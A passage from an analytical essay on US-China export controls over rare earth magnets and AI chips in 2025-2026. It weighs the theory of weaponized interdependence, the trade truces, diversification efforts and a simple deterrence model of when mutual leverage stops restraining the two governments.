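Cutting off magnets also does damage faster than cutting off chipmaking machines. A chip factory can keep running for some time without new machines, but a carmaker with a few weeks' supply of magnets has to stop production soon after deliveries end. But it is much easier to prepare for the loss of magnets, which can be stockpiled, than for the loss of the engineers who maintain lithography machines.

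Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called the October rules a "global supply-chain power grab". Farrell replies that China was closely copying what the United States had done for years.

### What license applicants reveal

Under China's 2024 export regulations, applicants submit contracts, technical descriptions of the goods, and evidence of who will use them and for what. Notice 61 would have extended this system to foreign exporters and required suppliers to pass along a declaration of how much controlled Chinese material each product contained. The companion notice required applicants to describe any technology they wanted to transfer, and required banks, shippers and online platforms to ask whether a client's exports needed a license.

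This is a kind of panopticon effect, though the information comes from paperwork rather than messages passing through a hub. With enough applications, Chinese officials could work out which foreign chip and defense companies have no other source of a particular magnet. Farrell cites reports that companies and governments in the United States, Europe, Japan, India and South Korea worried about how much corporate information China was requesting, and compares China's requests with the American demand for TSMC's data in 2021. The evidence that China can collect such information is stronger than the evidence of how it has used it.

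The requests could also weaken China's position. The historian Chris Miller, whom Farrell quotes, expects that resistance to them will speed up the search for other suppliers.

### The shortages of 2025

The April controls hurt foreign manufacturers within weeks. China exported about 1,200 metric tons of rare earth magnets in May 2025, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car in Japan. The IEA reports that other carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets and that some cut output or temporarily shut down. Exports recovered over the following months as China issued licenses, but magnets made elsewhere still cost significantly more.

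The shortage shows how much carmakers depended on China, but not how much of the delay was deliberate. China required licenses from everyone at once, including companies in countries it was not trying to punish, and a new licensing office may simply have been slow.

The IEA estimates that full use of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, including over $3 trillion in the car industry. This estimate is better read as a measure of exposure than as a forecast of losses, because some manufacturers would find substitutes and because it counts the value of the affected products, even though rare earths account for less than 1 percent of a car's value.

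### Does the theory cover minerals?

Farrell and Newman exclude commodities with many sellers from their theory, but this exclusion does not obviously apply to refined rare earths, most of which come from China. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint and that China has one in rare earth refining.

A near monopoly alone does not establish weaponized interdependence, since buyers' reliance on China could still be ordinary dependence between two countries. In 2025 Farrell and Newman argued that China's power comes from controlling processing technology rather than the minerals themselves. In October of that year, Farrell wrote that China had effectively banned exports of processing equipment to preserve its chokepoint for as long as possible. China's control of processing brings the case closer to the theory, because manufacturers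 in many countries rely on the same refineries, whose experience and specialized suppliers make them hard to displace.

MP Materials, a leading American rare earth producer, needed Chinese expertise even though it had its own ore. The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* reports that China's Shenghe Resources helped the company develop the Mountain Pass mine in California.

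The Chinese hub still differs from SWIFT in two ways. It is a national industry of many firms, and it has coercive value because one government has authority over nearly all of them. The government also promoted the industry for decades, so the hub did not arise mainly from companies' search for efficiency. Farrell and Newman's account of how hubs form therefore fits China less well than their two conditions for using one. In 2010 China had jurisdiction over the refineries but mostly lacked the formal institutions to exploit it, which it built after 2020.

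The 2019 article also predicted that targeted states might cut themselves off from networks, turn network effects against their adversaries or reshape the networks. Farrell considers that prediction confirmed, but it covers so many responses that China's choice of one is only modest evidence for the theory.

### Ways around Chinese supply

Some goods got past China's ban on sales to the United States, much as some AI chips got past the American ban. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 metric tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Some of the antimony appeared to come from China.

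Manufacturers can also learn to use less. Alfaro and colleagues tested this by comparing industries before and after the 2010 restrictions, using patents from eight world regions and exports from the 50 largest economies between 2002 and 2018. They measured each industry's exposure by adding up, for each rare earth:

amount the industry needs × difficulty of replacing that element

Outside China, industries one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4 percent more patents for using rare earths efficiently or replacing them. Their exports also grew 0.35 percentage points faster per year. The study found no clear increase in such patents or in export growth within China. In its model, other countries suffer considerable losses while technology is fixed, but innovation later offsets nearly all of them.

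These results compare more exposed industries with less exposed ones, so they do not show that the restrictions made other countries richer. The researchers also used a language model to identify patents that saved rare earths, and it may have misclassified some. Still, other evidence is consistent with the results. Japan's total demand for rare earths is 30 percent below its 2010 level, and BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors use none, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire*. However, ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, would make electric-car motors about 30 percent heavier.

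New supply has been slower to arrive. After the price surge of 2010, the Australian company Lynas did not begin refining in Malaysia until 2013. Mountain Pass reopened but closed again when its owner went bankrupt in 2015, then restarted in 2018 under MP Materials. In 2025 Lynas began producing dysprosium oxide in Malaysia, and MP Materials announced plans to expand its American magnet capacity to 10,000 metric tons a year, including a new plant due to start up in 2028.

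China's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The report projects that the share will fall to 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Measured by rare earth content, existing and announced projects outside China could mine more than 50,000 metric tons a year by 2035, but refine less than 40,000 and turn only about 18,000 into metals, alloys and magnets.

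The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, less than 1 percent of the annual production it considers at risk. A stockpile covering a year of exposed imports would cost around $200 million net to operate. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than equipment and expertise, which the October rules would have made harder to obtain. ORF America's *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification* forecasts that non-Chinese suppliers could meet a significant share of American magnet needs if planned projects reach scale by 2028, but that full independence will take longer, especially for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium.

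## Whether mutual dependence prevents a clean split

The United States and China can each interrupt something the other's industries need, and each is spending heavily to become less exposed. Farrell and Newman anticipated such efforts in 2019, writing that targeted states might withdraw from networks, retaliate through them or reshape them. A government's ability to do this would depend partly on its independence from domestic companies that profit from the existing network. Farrell and Newman also warned that as states weaponized interdependence more, "global supply chains may unravel."

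A few months later, Farrell and Newman sounded more doubtful that states could separate, arguing in "Chained to Globalization" (*Foreign Affairs*, early 2020) that it was too late to decouple. Companies had built their operations around shared networks that governments could not pull apart without enormous cost. Governments would therefore have to manage their vulnerabilities while staying connected. The two positions are compatible if the first describes what governments will attempt and the second what they can afford, but they suggest quite different futures for the chip industry.

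In *The Weaponized World Economy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Farrell and Newman date the true beginning of the age of weaponized interdependence to June of that year, when the United States had to bargain with a rival that had chokepoints of its own. They compare the spread of economic weapons to the spread of nuclear weapons, which forced American governments to develop doctrines and institutions for a world where others could strike back. They also argue that China is building its own set of linked energy technologies, including batteries and electric vehicles. China could gain self-sufficiency from these technologies, and other countries that adopt them could come to depend on China.

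The nuclear comparison explains why two governments might hold back, but it is imperfect because a country can look for another source of magnets or chips, while changing suppliers cannot protect its cities from missiles. Using an economic weapon also gives the target more reason to look for other suppliers.

### The bargains of 2025 and 2026

| Period | What the United States gave | What China gave |
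|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | Lifted new license requirements for chip design software; agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip | Agreed to approve rare earth exports |
| October to November 2025 | Suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies for a year; cut some tariffs | Suspended its October rare earth rules and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, each for about a year; promised to buy soybeans |
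| December 2025 to January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Announced nothing specific in return |
| September to November 2026 | Extended the trade truce to January 10, 2027 | Extended the truce and both mineral suspensions, one to January 10 and the other to January 27 |

The June deal followed a quick exchange of export restrictions. The two governments had agreed in May 2025 to pause most of their new tariffs, but American officials complained that China was still holding back rare earths. Later that month, the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licenses to sell chip design software to China. Negotiators meeting in London in June agreed to ease both sets of restrictions, and the United States lifted the software requirement in early July.

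In mid-July 2025, the United States also agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, after blocking those sales in April. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the 2023 American export limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the agreement on magnets. If Lutnick was right, the United States traded away a control it had justified on national security grounds. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, and officials had reason to present a concession to a company as a bargain with China. The concession brought Nvidia little revenue, because Chinese authorities soon discouraged companies from buying the chip.

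In the October truce, the United States suspended its September rule on subsidiaries, and China suspended its October rules on rare earths. Both kept their older controls, including the American limits on Nvidia's best chips and China's April licensing system. This returned the two countries to roughly where they had been in late summer, when they were already much further apart than a year earlier.

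President Trump announced in December that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS began reviewing applications case by case. The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20, with a total processing performance of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's roughly 2,400. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the decision followed the summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies and imposed a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips, which had to enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. China's leverage may have contributed to the decision, but the public record does not separate its effect from that of Huang's lobbying.

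Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026. Their meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September produced new trade and investment bodies, a $30 billion framework for tariff cuts and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The Washington summit also extended the truce for a short time. Desrochers, Kine and colleagues saw few signs of a breakthrough on China's hold over critical minerals (*Trump's do-no-harm summit with Xi*, 2026).

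### November 2026

On November 16 the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to AI chips, which limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent from data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), and its foreign ministry accused the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*).

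The American rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They announced no agreement on chips or minerals. China's foreign ministry said the two sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had already used in May. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned neither rare earths nor chip controls. Rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation.

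Five days later China made a concession by extending the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The suspension was due to end on November 27 but now runs until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on supplying American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). By early December, China had apparently not carried out its threat over the remote access rule.

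China suspended each set of controls for about a year in 2025, but extended each suspension by only two months in 2026. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) say that the new period roughly matches that of the trade truce. The shorter extensions therefore may not mean that China trusts the United States less. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they may extend the truce. Short extensions are useful to China either way, because it can decide again soon whether to restore the controls.

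Meanwhile Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter ending October 25 but had no plans to ship more. She did not explain why. Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving around 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

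### The argument that mutual leverage restrains both sides

Joseph Nye applied the liberal argument about mutual dependence to cyberattacks, writing that "entanglement" makes states less likely to launch attacks that would also hurt themselves. In the chip dispute, China would lose foreign lithography machines and their maintenance, while American manufacturers would lose Chinese magnets and materials. Neither side could quickly replace these.

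The two reversals of 2025 support this view. In both cases, one government imposed a new control, the other responded with its own, and within weeks they agreed to suspend or lift the newest measures. Without China's hold on rare earths, the United States would have had much less reason to give up restrictions on design software it had imposed only about a month earlier. China's decision to extend its suspension of mineral controls after the remote access rule took effect also supports it, since China passed up an easy opportunity to retaliate.

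China has continued to retaliate in milder ways. In August 2026 it answered American restrictions on goods including cotton, drones and robotic equipment by tightening controls on drone exports to the United States and listing several American organizations for countermeasures (Global Times, *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures*, 2026). It kept its rare earth rules suspended. Scholars of nuclear strategy have described a similar pattern, in which rivals afraid to use their most destructive weapons feel freer to fight smaller battles.

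Still, other things may have held the two governments back. The September extension kept the truce in place until after the American midterm elections, as the Trump administration wanted. China may also gain more by delivering on its promises slowly. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China has learned not to fulfill its side of a promise "all at once". By this account, Beijing gains more from threatening to renew controls than it would from renewing them.

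Mutual leverage also did not stop the United States from issuing the remote access rule. American officials may have thought that China was bluffing, or that the rule was worth the risk. Domestic politics may also explain the decision. Huang resigned that month amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and AsiaOne reports that the administration then sought to close loopholes in the chip controls. An official worried about looking weak on China at home may give less weight to a magnet shortage that has not happened yet.

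### The argument that dependence drives them apart

A government threatened with losing an essential input has good reason to find another source, even if the threat is later withdrawn. In July 2025, just after the deal to restore rare earth exports, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials and guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output. The Pentagon would have had little reason to do so if it had expected the deal to solve the problem.

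China's treatment of the H200 is stronger evidence, because the Chinese government turned away chips it could have had. It would take almost 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to match the total processing performance of 600,000 H200s. Chinese AI companies wanted more computing power, and some seem to have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through other countries. Beijing still held back the legal ones to reduce its dependence on American technology. Part of the reason may be that a large supply of Nvidia chips would take customers from Huawei while it is trying to improve its own chips.

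In their 2025 article "Driven to Self-Reliance", Yeling Tan, Mark Dallas, Farrell and Newman examined how American pressure has changed relations between the Chinese state and its technology companies. China's leaders had long wanted more domestic technology, but companies competing in world markets often preferred better foreign components. After the United States acted against ZTE and Huawei, relying on those components became a business risk, so companies had their own reasons to buy from Chinese suppliers and help them improve. This is relevant to the condition Farrell and Newman attached to their 2019 prediction, because American controls weakened the domestic interests that might have resisted a move toward self-reliance.

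Chinese companies have not fully accepted separation, or Beijing would not need to withhold import approvals. The gap between what they want and what their government permits still works against separation, but less than it did before 2018.

In "A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation", the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger show how such decisions can add up. In their model, a dominant country gains influence by threatening to cut others off from its goods or financial services. Large networks are productive, so the alternatives are poor substitutes and the threat is more powerful. Other countries can protect themselves by shifting toward domestic suppliers, though they lose some efficiency. But each country that shifts makes the shared network smaller and less valuable to the rest, giving them more reason to shift too. Together, the countries fragment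 the system more than is good for them, even though each may be acting sensibly on its own.

The model is mainly applied to financial services and mostly concerns countries that face a dominant power, so it does not directly describe two powers that can each coerce the other. It probably applies best to third countries. If South Korean, Japanese and European companies all buy fewer Chinese magnets, non-Chinese refiners get the volume they need to lower their prices, which makes it easier for the next buyer to switch away from Chinese suppliers.

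Separation is also spreading beyond chips. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### How much replacement is enough

Either side can escape most of the danger by replacing only part of what it buys from the other. By Fishman's test, a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, so a country can lose its chokepoint while remaining the largest supplier. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger similarly find that coercive power rises disproportionately as a country approaches control of an entire sector, so modest diversification in a few key sectors could provide a good deal of security.

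A standard formula from trade economics shows why. Suppose that buyers can partly substitute one supplier for another, and that they lose suppliers who had accounted for a share *w* of their spending. If the remaining suppliers keep their prices the same, the effective cost of the input rises by a factor of:

(1 − w)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily buyers can switch. If σ is 3, losing a country with 95 percent of the market multiplies the cost by about 4.5. At 85 percent, China's current share of rare earth refining, the factor is 2.6. At 70 percent, the share the IEA projects for 2035, it is 1.8. The projected fall would therefore roughly halve the cost increase, from about 160 percent to about 80 percent, even though China would still refine most of the world's rare earths. This value of σ is only an example, and switching would be much harder in the first months of a shortage.

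By this reasoning, neither government needs a clean split. Both could keep trading while holding enough alternative capacity to withstand a cutoff. But that capacity would weaken the mutual leverage that may now be restraining them.

### An illustration of when restraint ends

A simple model makes the last point more exact. Suppose that a government is considering a new export control. It expects to gain *g* from the control and to suffer retaliation that would cost it *L* if it had done nothing to prepare. If it has replaced a share *s* of its exposure, the retaliation costs only (1 − s)L. The government imposes the control if:

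g > (1 − s)L

With g = 30 and L = 100, an unprepared government holds back because it would gain 30 and lose 100 to retaliation. If it replaced half of its exposure, it would still lose 50. Once *s* passes 0.7, it would lose less than 30, so it goes ahead even though up to 30 percent of its original exposure to the other side remains.

The target can prepare too. If it has replaced a share *t* of what it used to need, the control does less damage, and the gain might fall to (1 − t)g. When the target is halfway there, the gain is only 15, and the first government has to replace more than 85 percent of its own exposure before acting is worthwhile. If the two sides replace their exposure at the same rate, the gain of 30 and the loss of 100 shrink in proportion, so the control is never worthwhile. They could move all the way to a clean split without either one imposing controls. In this model,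 the danger arises when one side has made itself safe and the other is still exposed.

The numbers are invented, and the model omits a good deal. It treats retaliation as certain, although China threatened countermeasures in November and then apparently held off. It treats a control as all or nothing, whereas governments can tighten rules gradually and see what happens. It also ignores timing, though a government that expects its leverage to shrink may want to use it while it still works, and a stockpile of magnets can protect a country for a year even if it hasn't replaced any of its suppliers.

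The single number *s* does not capture the most important difficulty for chips. A factory with domestic versions of 95 percent of its equipment still cannot print advanced patterns if the missing 5 percent is the lithography machine. China is furthest behind in lithography, and other countries have a similar gap in the late stages of rare earth processing.
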